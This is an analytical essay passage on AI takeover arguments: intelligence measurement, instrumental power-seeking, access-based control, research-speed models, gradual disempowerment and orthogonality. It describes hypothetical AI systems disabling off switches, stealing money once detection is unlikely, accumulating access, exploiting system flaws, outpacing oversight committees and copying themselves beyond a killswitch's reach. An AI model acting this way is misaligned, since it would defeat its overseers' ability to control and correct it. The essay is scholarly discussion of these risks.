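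Measuring intelligence with a single number would require dividing all thinking into types of task, deciding how much each type counts, measuring performance on every one and combining the results. The method might also lower the total for severe incompetence at an important task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow that this procedure would produce a score, say 3.56 on Model X, but they say there would always be a Model Y, about equally plausible, that gave a very different result.

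Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", combining superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within a single domain. Their main example is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Researchers can make it mislabel a picture by changing the picture too slightly for people to notice. Many critics took this as proof that such programs understand nothing, but in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers respond consistently to features of the altered pictures that humans cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors with optical illusions, which people do not treat as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

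On their view, silly mistakes are little evidence that AI is harmless. Because intelligence has many dimensions, an absurd error reveals a blind spot but nothing about the other dimensions. It might show low intelligence overall if intelligence were a single quantity. By the same reasoning, a brilliant score on an IQ test is little evidence of what else a system can do. They also develop the philosopher Susan Schneider's critique of the linear model and take up her warning that people who wait for AI to become like a normal human before they worry about superintelligence may be caught off guard, because AI may never pass through a humanlike stage.

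### Weights that change the winner

The choice of weights can decide which system ranks highest. In a small example, three systems, A, B and C, take the same three tests.

| System | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 70 | 66.7 | 74 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 65 | 68.3 | 65.5 |
| C | 95 | 85 | 80 | 86.7 | 88.5 |

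With equal weights, B is slightly ahead of A. If Test 1 counts for half the total, Test 2 for a fifth and Test 3 for the rest, A is comfortably ahead. If the weights are w₁, w₂ and w₃, A's lead over B is 30w₁ − 40w₂ + 5w₃, which is positive or negative depending on how much Test 2 counts. The scores don't determine which weights to use, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that the ranking of A and B is arbitrary without an independent reason to prefer one set of weights.

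C, by contrast, scores higher than both A and B under any positive weights. Its lead over A is 5w₁ + 45w₂ + 10w₃, and its lead over B is 35w₁ + 5w₂ + 15w₃. C also leads under more complicated formulas, including one that penalizes severe incompetence, provided that a higher mark on any test always raises the total. Someone who rejects the single scale can therefore still say, without any arbitrary choice, that C did better than A and B.

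But this depends on which tests are on the list. A fourth test on which C scores 10 and A scores 50 would put A ahead if it counted for enough. Superiority in every domain removes the need to weigh the domains against each other, but someone still has to decide which domains to include.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing a list by including every environment that a computer program could generate. They wanted a definition that would fit systems very different from humans, as *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on alien forms of machine intelligence, points out. Informally, their 2007 definition makes intelligence an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is

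Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simpler environments have a smaller K(μ). Σ adds up the results for all the environments.

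The factor 2^(−K(μ)) sets the weight of each environment. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The formula gives every agent a single number, and success in simple environments counts most. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting with a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses to complicated ones.

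One objection to the weighting is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters every length by at most a fixed number of bits. Theorists often ignore this difference, but here ten extra bits cut an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. Someone who wanted chess programs to score very high could invent a language in which chess had one of the shortest programs. The formula therefore produces a different scale for each language, much as in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's story of Model X and Model Y.

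The preference for simple environments is also questionable if one cares about power over humans. An election campaign or a hospital is a very complicated environment, and the formula gives each such environment a tiny weight. Anyone who used the measure would also have to approximate it, because no program can compute K(μ) in every case.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Legg and Hutter's definition as related to their own, but they argue that there is no non-arbitrary way to weigh all possible goals and environments. The formula is still useful because it shows exactly where that choice of weights enters. It also shows why no agent can be superior at everything. For any agent, however capable, one can describe an environment that rewards only the actions this agent would not take, and a much simpler agent that happens to take them will do better there. So when Bostrom defines superintelligence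 by performance in virtually all domains *of interest*, the definition depends heavily on which domains count as being of interest.

### Doing without the scale

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, answered Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He compares intelligence to playing centre field in baseball, which takes several skills, such as running, throwing and hitting, that don't reduce to one. Every major-league centre fielder is still far better at it than Felten, because each beats him by a wide margin at every skill. Felten therefore accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but denies that this makes "smarter than humans" meaningless. He expects machines to overtake people in one dimension after another, with no single moment at which they become more intelligent.

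One of his readers replied that everyone knows the components of centre fielding, and asked whether we understand the components of intelligence as well. That is a fair question, but it bears mainly on whether we could tell that a system had surpassed us in every respect, and much less on whether a system could do so.

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a satirical paper, makes a similar reply by applying the critics' reasoning to size. In its mock argument, "human-level largeness" might mean human height, weight, volume or some more complex trait. Since there are infinitely many ways to measure largeness, any future machine will surely be larger than humans by some measures and smaller by others, and the prediction of larger-than-human machines is therefore, it concludes, "not even wrong". The conclusion is false because a cargo ship is clearly bigger than a sailor, even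 without an agreed measure of largeness.

Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, uses this comparison in *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* to defend the line from the village idiot to Einstein as a harmless simplification. The comparison shows that an enormous difference can exist without a single measure, but it is less helpful for judging whether such a difference is likely between minds. A ship exceeds a sailor in height, weight and volume because these quantities tend to increase together in solid objects. Mitchell disputes whether intellectual abilities increase together in machines.

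Another argument from Reeves avoids this problem. He concedes that adult humans do not beat chimpanzees at everything. But humans can irrigate deserts, eradicate diseases and drive a car on the Moon, and chimpanzees survive because humans let them. The chimpanzees' remaining advantages stopped mattering at some point, though it may be impossible to say exactly when. He fears AI systems that acquire this sort of ability to reshape the world, even if they are bad at other things.

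This means the capability-gap argument needs neither a single scale nor superiority in every domain. It requires superiority only in the few domains that bring power, which might include persuasion, strategy, computer security and the design of new technology. A squirrel's memory for acorns is not such a domain, since it has not helped squirrels against foresters. In the example with three tests, if control depended on Test 1 alone, A would have the advantage over B, although nobody could say which was more intelligent overall.

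The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), makes a comparable move with Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. He replaces intelligence with an unspecified capacity, G, and asks for the following:

- Systems with more G are correspondingly better at creating systems with more G.
- People can create a system that has more G than they do.
- G is correlated with some other capacity, H, that people care about, so that large enough increases in G bring increases in H.

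G could be skill at designing AI systems, and H could be skill at political strategy. The argument then needs no measure of intelligence as a whole, but someone must still show that a suitable G exists and that H in fact rises with it. H would not rise with G in a system that became ever better at designing AI and no better at anything else.

The uneven profile also matters because a weakness at one necessary task can ruin a plan. One reader of Reeves's post expects even very skilled AI systems to keep doing things that look incredibly dumb and harm the systems themselves. They may learn to avoid the tasks they do badly, as people turn on the light before entering a dark room, but a system that attempts something really big will probably run into some of those tasks anyway. The reader thinks the risk to humanity remains but would look weirder than in the usual stories, where the AI smoothly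 solves every problem.

### An Einstein a thousand times faster

Aaronson admitted to Pinker that he had no principled definition of superintelligence and instead offered the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. It would start from the physics of 1904 and discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson then adds equally fast versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, each able to work with thousands of copies of itself. He thinks such a group would soon be the predominant intellectual force on Earth. His example doesn't require ranking different kinds of mind, because it only makes familiar minds faster and more numerous.

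Pinker objected that nobody is building AI by copying Einstein's brain. He also argued that Einstein was not a genius in many fields. In politics, for example, Einstein thought that only a world government could prevent humanity's self-destruction, and producing such opinions in seconds would hardly count as superintelligence. Speed also helps little with problems whose size grows exponentially. If a theory consists of a series of yes-or-no choices, each further choice doubles the number of possible theories, so a thousandfold increase in speed allows for only about ten more choices. Laboratories, space probes and clinical trials would also still run at their usual pace.

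Aaronson answered the point about exponential search in a comment, saying that the simulated Einstein has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the space of theories as well as the extra speed. This seems right. Speeding up blind guessing a thousandfold would achieve little, but the simulation would work out in a year what would have taken Einstein a thousand. Pinker's point about laboratories is harder to answer, at least for discoveries that depend on new data. It matters less for planning, programming or persuasion, where much of the work is thinking and talking.

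In their second exchange, Pinker compared superintelligence with Superman's powers. He argued that anyone can define flight, X-ray vision and super-strength and would recognise them on sight, but that no single physiology provides them all and steroids won't produce them. Aaronson took this as a concession that the idea of superintelligence is coherent, since people could recognise it when they saw it, which leaves only the question of whether anyone can build it. He saw no reason why evolution should have brought intelligence near its physical limits, because the birth canal and the energy supply limited the size of the human brain, and skill at number theory did not help our ancestors survive.

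He also imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a device for sending messages, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult sums. The sceptic might reasonably ask why one invention should do all these unrelated things. Pinker's counterexample was the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner, which people predicted in the 1960s and which was physically possible but never worth the trouble. Neither example shows which kind of invention superintelligence would be. By then, the two were no longer arguing about the definition of intelligence but about step 2, the forecast that such systems will exist.

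### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch reaches a similar conclusion to Kelly's from nearly the opposite premise. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. If he is right, no mind can stand to us as we stand to ants. Reconstructed in steps, his reasoning is roughly this:

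1. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
2. Human thought has a comparable universality. People can create explanations of things far outside the conditions in which they evolved, such as the insides of stars.
3. Where people lack speed or memory, they can make up for it with writing, computers and other tools.
4. An AI could therefore be faster than humans and have a larger memory, but it could not have an explanation that humans were unable to grasp.

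On this view, an ant is different because it creates no explanations. Humans have crossed a threshold that ants have not, and there is no higher one. Kelly denies that human minds are general-purpose, so he and Deutsch cannot both be right about humans, though both reject extending the scale of intelligence far beyond Einstein.

The second step, from universal computation to universal explanation, is doubtful. A laptop is a universal computer, apart from its limited memory, yet it understands nothing about stars. Universality in computing is therefore not enough by itself, and Deutsch needs the record of science to support the further claim. That record is impressive, and it counts against the extreme gap in Conitzer's stories about ants, in which no amount of explanation would help. But people's success so far cannot rule out truths that are too hard for them to understand.

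Even if Deutsch is entirely right, his conclusion is about what humans could understand with enough time and memory, and they may have neither in a contest for control. Kelly himself objects to arguments from universal computation on these grounds. He argues that all computation is equivalent if one ignores time and storage, but that in the real world time can be a matter of life and death. A person with a pencil could carry out the steps of any program, but at one step a second, a billion steps would take more than thirty years.

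Speed alone would be enough to create a serious disadvantage. If an AI thinks a thousand times faster than the committee supervising it, it has the equivalent of about nineteen years to prepare its next proposal while the committee spends a week studying the current one. The committee might be able to understand each proposal but lack the time to examine it fully.

Memory and numbers add to this, but not equally. *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone sped up tenfold would find it ten times faster, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one. Numbers help more when the work divides easily, as when thousands of copies each negotiate with a different company. The guide adds that there is no obvious way to multiply the *quality* of someone's intelligence by ten.

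Deutsch can reply that humans may use the same computers to speed up their own thinking. Whether this would preserve their control depends on what the computers do. People who use a machine to store notes or check sums still make the judgements themselves, but if they are too slow to read every proposal and the machine has to decide which ones deserve attention, they have handed over part of the decision.

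## The objection that control does not follow from intelligence

Someone can grant that an AI system would be far better than people at planning, persuasion and science, and still deny step 3a, the claim that the more intelligent party ends up in control. Some critics think such a system would not want to rule anyone. Others think power depends on money, access and institutions, which intelligence does not automatically bring. Still others argue that even a brilliant system would have to wait for its experiments to finish.

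### No wish to dominate

Pinker and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, have argued that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Pinker defines intelligence as a means of reaching goals, not a source of them. Humans want to rise above their rivals because they descend from animals that competed for food, mates and rank. AI systems have no such ancestry, so on this view they have no reason to share the drive.

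Bostrom also separates intelligence from goals in his orthogonality thesis, but he draws a different conclusion. Pinker and LeCun infer that intelligence alone would not make a system want to rule, and that engineers have no reason to build in that desire. Bostrom infers that intelligence alone would not make a system care about people either.

The evolutionary explanation is also incomplete. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of ambition and rivalry, and they might pick up some of the motives it describes.

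A stronger reply is that an AI system with no interest in ruling people can still seek power because power has *instrumental value*, meaning that it is useful for getting something else. *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), a critical review of Bostrom's book, summarises two of the book's examples. In one, a system whose only goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, gathers the resources of the Earth and then of the galaxy to build more computers. In the other, a system told to make exactly one million paperclips makes them and then exhausts the universe's resources checking that it counted correctly.

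Russell's machine that disables its off switch illustrates the same argument. Money, computing power and freedom from interruption help with many goals, so systems with very different goals have a reason to acquire them.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) conclude in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that resources, continued operation and freedom of action could become valuable to a system that does not want them for their own sake, depending on the system and its constraints. They add that not every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

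Suppose an AI system has 5,000 dollars to organise a conference. It could organise a better one with 50,000 dollars, but if it tried to steal the extra money, its owners would probably catch it and shut it down, and there would be no conference. The theft would not be worth the risk. A far more capable system would be less likely to get caught, so a large capability gap can make power worth seeking for a system whose goal was harmless when it was weak. This assumes that the system has no objection to theft.

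The paperclip example also depends on the system trying to be as certain as possible, whatever that takes. A system that needed only 99.9 per cent certainty would count its paperclips once or twice and stop. The argument therefore does not show that almost any goal would lead a system to seek control, but it does show that an AI system could be dangerous without aiming to dominate anyone.

### Power from resources, access and institutions

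The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, object to the word "intelligence" because it conflates capability with power. They argue that human power comes from using tools rather than from raw intelligence. People who lived 30,000 years ago probably had much the same brains as people today, but they could not cross an ocean or cure an infection. In a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, Kapoor argued that even capable AI systems depend on human and institutional choices to gain power in the real world.

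Those choices come at several stages. Someone has to turn a model into a product, and people and organisations have to adopt it and change how they work. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan points to a big gap between models and products. AI can pass the bar exam, for example, but a lawyer's job involves different work from answering exam questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to remain mainly with people and organisations. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who quotes their essay on his blog, they think working with AI and controlling it will make up a growing share of people's jobs. Their methods of control include audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and *least privilege*, the rule that a system gets only the access it needs for its task. These can limit what a system does even if its goals are bad.

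However, Narayanan and Kapoor do not really grant the capability gap. They consider superintelligence an incoherent idea and describe a world with advanced AI without claiming to know what comes after it. Their distinction between capability and power is still useful to someone who expects a large gap, but their confidence that people will stay in charge applies to a world without one.

Davis grants more for the sake of argument but still questions whether control would follow. Bostrom points out that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular gain in power. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to relate to humans as a human relates to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if the relation were more like that of an elephant to a mouse, since an elephant has a far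 bigger brain but does not control the lives of mice. He also doubts that intelligence alone would let a machine outsmart eight billion people united against being enslaved or exterminated.

The elephant is a good counterexample to the claim that a larger brain always brings control. It is less reassuring about AI, because elephants lack language, science and machinery, which made the last small increase in brain size so important. An AI system trained on human knowledge would start with language and science, and could operate much of the machinery.

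Davis advises keeping AI away from dangerous equipment and using conventional programs, whose behaviour people understand very well, to run the power grid and nuclear weapons. Davis also recommends hiding a device in any robot that might try to preserve itself, so that a signal can cut its power or set off a small grenade. This would be a serious obstacle for a single robot, but much less of one for software that had copied itself to other computers or that people depended on too heavily to switch off.

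Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, expresses the same idea as a formula. He gives an agent scores between 0 and 1 for intelligence (I), relevant knowledge (K) and control (C). By control he means the actions an agent can carry out with its present permissions, tools and physical access, so "access" is a clearer word for it here. Its impact on the world is then

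I × K × C + K × C + C

The first term covers what the agent achieves by discovering things, the second by following known procedures, and the third through access alone. A system with perfect intelligence and knowledge but an access score of 0.1 gets 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, while a ruler with complete access but no intelligence or knowledge gets 1. Luuk is thinking of leaders of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state and used it to do enormous harm.

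He calls the formula an accounting device and does not claim that it is an accurate law. The ruler wins because Luuk built it so that nothing happens without access. It also describes a single moment, whereas the defenders of step 3a claim that an intelligent system would *gain* access over time. It could do so in several ways:

- It could earn access. A system that handles small tasks well gets larger ones.
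- It could buy access. A system that makes money by trading or writing software could pay for computers and for people to act on its behalf.
- People could simply grant it access, because a system that can do more is more useful to them.

Luuk answers a different version of the worry, in which the system tricks people. He argues that persuading one employee is not enough in a well-designed organisation, because important actions need approval from several people through separate channels. This is a good defence against deception, but it helps less if the whole organisation wants the system to have more access. Luuk notes that commercial pressure favours letting AI systems take a wide range of actions, and that approval steps cause delays which companies have an incentive to remove.

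Others argue that every complex system has some flaw that would let an intruder take it over, and that a superintelligence would find it. Luuk accepts that if this were true, restricting access would ultimately be futile and only alignment could keep people safe. But he denies that superintelligence implies it. The AI would have to find the flaw, have the information and access to exploit it, and act before anyone responded. Whether it could do all three depends on how people had built the particular system it was attacking.

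### The time experiments take

Luuk also argues that the need for physical testing limits how quickly an AI could develop new technology. Many stories about a rapid AI takeover involve such technology, for example advanced nanotechnology or biotechnology. Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, says that in his own field chemists need days or weeks to synthesise a compound, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. A more intelligent AI could choose better compounds to test, but it could not make patients' bodies respond faster.

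His model treats research as a search through a pool of hypotheses. A fraction r of the pool is productive, which means that testing one of those hypotheses leads to progress. The agent has a skill β between 0 and 1, and each step works as follows:

1. With probability β, the agent picks the best productive hypothesis.
2. Otherwise it picks at random, and has a chance r of finding a productive one.
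3. It tests its choice, which takes the same fixed time however skilled it is.

The chance of picking a productive hypothesis is therefore β + (1 − β)r. To compare two agents, Luuk divides one chance by the other:

M = [β₁ + (1 − β₁)r] / [β₂ + (1 − β₂)r]

M is how many times faster the more skilled agent reaches its next success, on average. For an agent with a β of 0.9 and another with a β of 0.1, the results are:

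| Productive fraction r | Chance at β = 0.9 | Chance at β = 0.1 | Advantage M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Skill matters most when nearly every hypothesis is unproductive. When all of them are productive, the two agents do equally well, because even a random choice succeeds. The more skilled agent's advantage never exceeds the ratio of their skills, which is nine here, however hard the problem is.

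Luuk then simulated the search. Each world had 100 genuine hypotheses, some of which the agent could test only after confirming others, and most worlds also contained duds. He ran every scenario 100 times and measured how long each agent took to make all the progress open to it. In the scenarios with approvals, waiting for permission made ten especially important tests take 20 times as long in the digital world and 5 times as long in the physical one.

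| Scenario | Known at the start | Duds per genuine hypothesis | Time per test | Mean time, β = 0.1 | Mean time, β = 0.9 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | 0 | 1 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 3 | 1 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 10% | 9 | 1 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital with approvals | 10% | 9 | 1 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 10% | 9 | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
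| Physical with approvals | 10% | 9 | 100 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Luuk uses the first two scenarios to pose a dilemma for people who expect a sudden takeover. Adding duds raises the skilled agent's advantage from 1.8 to 7.5 because the other agent wastes more time, while the skilled agent's own time hardly changes. In the physical world, even an agent that always picks the best available hypothesis needs 902 units of time, since it still has to run about nine tests of 100 units each.

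Suppose that each physical test takes a month. The agent with a β of 0.9 then needs about ten months, which rules out the takeover within a couple of weeks that Luuk argues against. But the agent with a β of 0.1 needs more than seven years. A government or company with a six-year lead in an important technology would have an enormous advantage, and so would an AI system. The simulation is therefore evidence against a sudden loss of control through new physical technology, but step 3a doesn't specify how soon control would be lost.

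The results for approvals are similar. In the digital world, approvals make the skilled agent take almost five times as long but the other agent only 1.6 times as long, so Luuk concludes that they are especially effective against superintelligent systems. The skilled agent still finishes in about a third of the other's time.

The ninefold cap also depends on giving the weaker agent a β of 0.1, and nobody has measured the β of human scientists. When Luuk ran the same scenarios with a much weaker agent (β = 0.009), the cap rose to 100-fold, and the skilled agent was about 55 times faster in the physical world without approvals.

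The model's most important assumption is that a test always takes the same time. A real researcher can find a faster test, or design one experiment that settles many questions, as when a chemist screens thousands of compounds at once. Luuk replies that someone has to test the new method too, but he concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that his simulation does not include this. Each simulated test also gives only a yes or a no and reveals nothing about the other hypotheses. He presents the model as an illustration of his argument, not a description of real AI systems.

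The model also does not allow an agent to learn anything by reasoning alone. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence might infer a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk replies that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012. He also argues that Archimedes could not have arrived at relativity without the mathematics and measurements of the next two thousand years. Archimedes is the better example, because an AI system might act on a correct prediction, such as the one from 1964, before anyone confirmed it. But an AI system would start with everything people have learned since Archimedes, and Luuk accepts that if existing knowledge is enough for a catastrophe, the time needed for discovery offers little protection.

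He also exempts purely digital domains, such as finding weaknesses in software, breaking into networks and manipulating financial systems. The advantage is still capped there, but a test may take a fraction of a second. This is a large exemption, because these activities can bring money and access, which a system could use to pay for slower work in laboratories. Luuk therefore recommends putting "physics in the loop", for instance by requiring a physical key or several people's approval before a digital system can do anything critical.

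### Gradual disempowerment

The critics of step 3a argue that a large capability gap is not sufficient for loss of control. It may not be necessary either. Sienicki and Sienicki use the term "capability–control gap" for the difference between what AI systems can do and what developers, governments and other institutions can understand, monitor and interrupt. Fairly limited systems can create this gap if people use them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. Chin and colleagues also point out that humans can lose control without any AI system gaining it.

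Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this could happen to humanity as a whole. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. But they think it matters more that these systems need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

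#### The economy

A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply it, and because someone finds her work useful enough to pay for. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers have received around 60 per cent of national income for over a century. If AI systems did most of the work, most of that income would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

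Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between companies to drive the change, just as it drives the delegation of decisions. They also expect people to stop preparing for jobs that machines may soon do, which would make those jobs easier to automate.

In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on investments or government payments while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. Butler expected something similar. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can no longer afford necessities. People may also lose all say in economic decisions. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence.

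#### Culture

Ideas have always needed human minds to spread. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage it could do. If AI systems wrote, recommended and passed on most of what people read and watched, harmful ideas could keep spreading even if they destroyed the communities that believed in them.

The one early example in the paper is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now make other companies' models behave the same way. The example shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another through the culture. But Sydney spread largely because people found it fascinating, and Kulveit and colleagues say it did little harm.

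#### The state

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and this gives citizens some influence even in dictatorships. Soldiers, for example, can refuse to fire on a crowd that may include their relatives. AI systems could provide the revenue, do the paperwork and police the streets without such family ties, which would weaken citizens' influence. Elections might continue, but politicians would depend on AI systems to draft the laws and explain what they mean.

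Kulveit and colleagues compare this with *rentier states*, whose governments rely on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is helpful but does not show that the outcome is inevitable. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one.

#### Why one system might not correct another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed AI companies and shared out the money, citizens would depend on a government that no longer needed them. The payments would solve the economic problem only as long as the state acted in their interests. Meanwhile, the companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

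In this account, it is enough for AI systems to be cheaper than people, even if they don't seek power, disobey anyone or far exceed human intelligence. But they must compete with people in *nearly every* role. After earlier inventions, workers moved to tasks that the machines could not do. Calculators took over arithmetic, for example, but people still decided what to calculate. If AI systems remained poor at some essential jobs, the people who did those jobs would still have bargaining power.

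#### Would people resist?

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The many feedback loops in their account all make the problem worse. Jedlička expects people to notice what is happening, disagree about it and organise, so the process might slow down, branch or reverse. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

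Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they expect. A sound bank will fail if enough customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before such AI exists.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They doubt that people would manage to coordinate, because the companies that gained from automation would have growing influence over politics and culture. Jedlička's criticism is still fair, since past technologies have met with strikes, bans and regulation. But he shows only that resistance is likely, and it could still fail. Workers can strike effectively only while their employers need them, so they would have the most leverage early on, when they had lost little and the least reason to act.

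Expecting machines to take over a job could also make people more dependent on them. A student who believes that machines will soon do translation may decide not to become a translator, and an agency that believes the same may stop hiring trainees. A few years later there are fewer good human translators, and the agency has to use machines.

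## Whether a far more capable AI would disregard humans

Step 3b of the argument is the prediction that a far more intelligent party will disregard the interests of a weaker one, whether or not it has any right to. If an AI system became so powerful that nobody could force it to consider human interests, how it treated people would depend on what it wanted and what it could gain from them. It might be indifferent to humans, reason its way to morality, care about humans just enough to spare them, or find them worth trading with.

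### Indifference

The physicist Stephen Hawking illustrated indifference with engineers who flood an anthill for a hydroelectric project, drowning the ants despite having nothing against them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has suggested that people who wonder how superintelligent beings would treat them should look at how humans treat animals.

*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) describes human treatment of animals as ranging from care to exploitation. People treat pets almost as persons and livestock as tools of industry. A pig is not obviously less intelligent than a dog, though people often justify their treatment of livestock by saying the animals have simpler minds. What people want from each animal explains the difference in treatment better than the size of the gap in intelligence between humans and that animal.

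Bouneffouf and colleagues also imagine a household robot that earns rewards only for keeping a home clean, safe and energy-efficient. The home contains a toy robot that keeps malfunctioning and a simulated pet that needs charging. The household robot might help them, or it might save electricity by keeping the pet away from the charger. Greater intelligence would make it better at either, but its rewards give it no reason to help unless helping benefits the household.

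Bostrom (2012) made this point more generally in *The Superintelligent Will*. By "intelligence" he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. Since a search for the best plan can serve any end, he argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis because intelligence and goals can be pictured as perpendicular axes on a graph. The exceptions are minor. For example, a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

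Bostrom's examples of possible goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and calculating the digits of pi forever. He warns against dismissing such goals as absurd for an intelligent being based on the minds we know, because human minds are all very similar. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different, but their brains were nearly identical in structure.

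### From possible goals to likely ones

The orthogonality thesis does not imply that a superintelligent system must be callous, because the possible goals include devotion to human welfare. Bostrom allows that people might, with deliberate effort, build a superintelligence with that goal. The capability gap alone is therefore not enough to predict whether such a system would care about humans or neglect them. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people overstate the danger by moving from the claim that hostile goals are possible to the claim that they are likely.

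Someone who predicts disregard needs two further premises:

- Goals that include real concern for humans are rare, or hard to give to an AI system.
- Humans use something the system wants, or stand in its way.

The word "rare" in the first premise could mean that caring goals make up a tiny share of all possible goals. That is probably true but shows little, because developers do not pick goals at random. The claim that caring goals are *hard to instil* is more serious. Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis does not imply that people who knew how to build a superintelligence could easily give it a goal that respects humans. He thinks it would probably be easier to build one that cares only about the digits of pi. Another difficulty is that developers reward behaviour but, like Cotra's eight-year-old heir, cannot directly see the goal behind it.

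For the second premise, Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, explains how a system completely indifferent to humans could kill them all. It could take the energy in plants and animals as well as the much larger supply from the Sun. Surrounding the Sun with solar collectors would freeze the Earth even if the system never touched anything on it. Humans might also build a second superintelligence, and a system that wanted no rivals might find it easier to remove people than to watch them forever.

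Soares considers the objection that people have not killed all the cows. He replies that people cannot yet turn the material in a cow into anything they would find more useful. The horse population fell sharply after cars arrived, and many of the remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them around. An AI system that felt this way about humans would spare them, but Soares thinks nobody knows how to build one.

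He repeatedly told his critics that his argument is conditional, and that the system kills humans if it does not care about them at all. The argument therefore supports the second premise but not the first. The energy argument also assumes that the system can rebuild the solar system, which is a much larger assumption than that it thinks better than people do.

### Moral truth and the motive to follow it

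Some people expect the opposite, that a wide enough gap would protect humans. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. Some moral claims are objectively true.
2. A better reasoner discovers more of these truths.
3. Anyone who fully understands a moral truth will act on it.
4. One of these truths is that human interests matter.

If all four steps held, a superintelligent AI might treat people better than people treat each other. The argument has some appeal because people sometimes change their goals after thinking about what is right.

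Step 3 is the hardest to defend, because knowing what is right is different from caring about it. A con artist may understand exactly why his victim would call the trick wrong, and use that understanding to keep her from noticing it. An AI system could similarly predict every conclusion a moral philosopher would reach, and treat them only as useful facts about philosophers.

The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act and that some desire is always necessary. If so, step 3 fails. Bostrom adds that the orthogonality thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong:

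- A system might have other desires strong enough to override the motive that a moral belief produced.
- It might become extremely intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that would motivate it.
- It might work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires.

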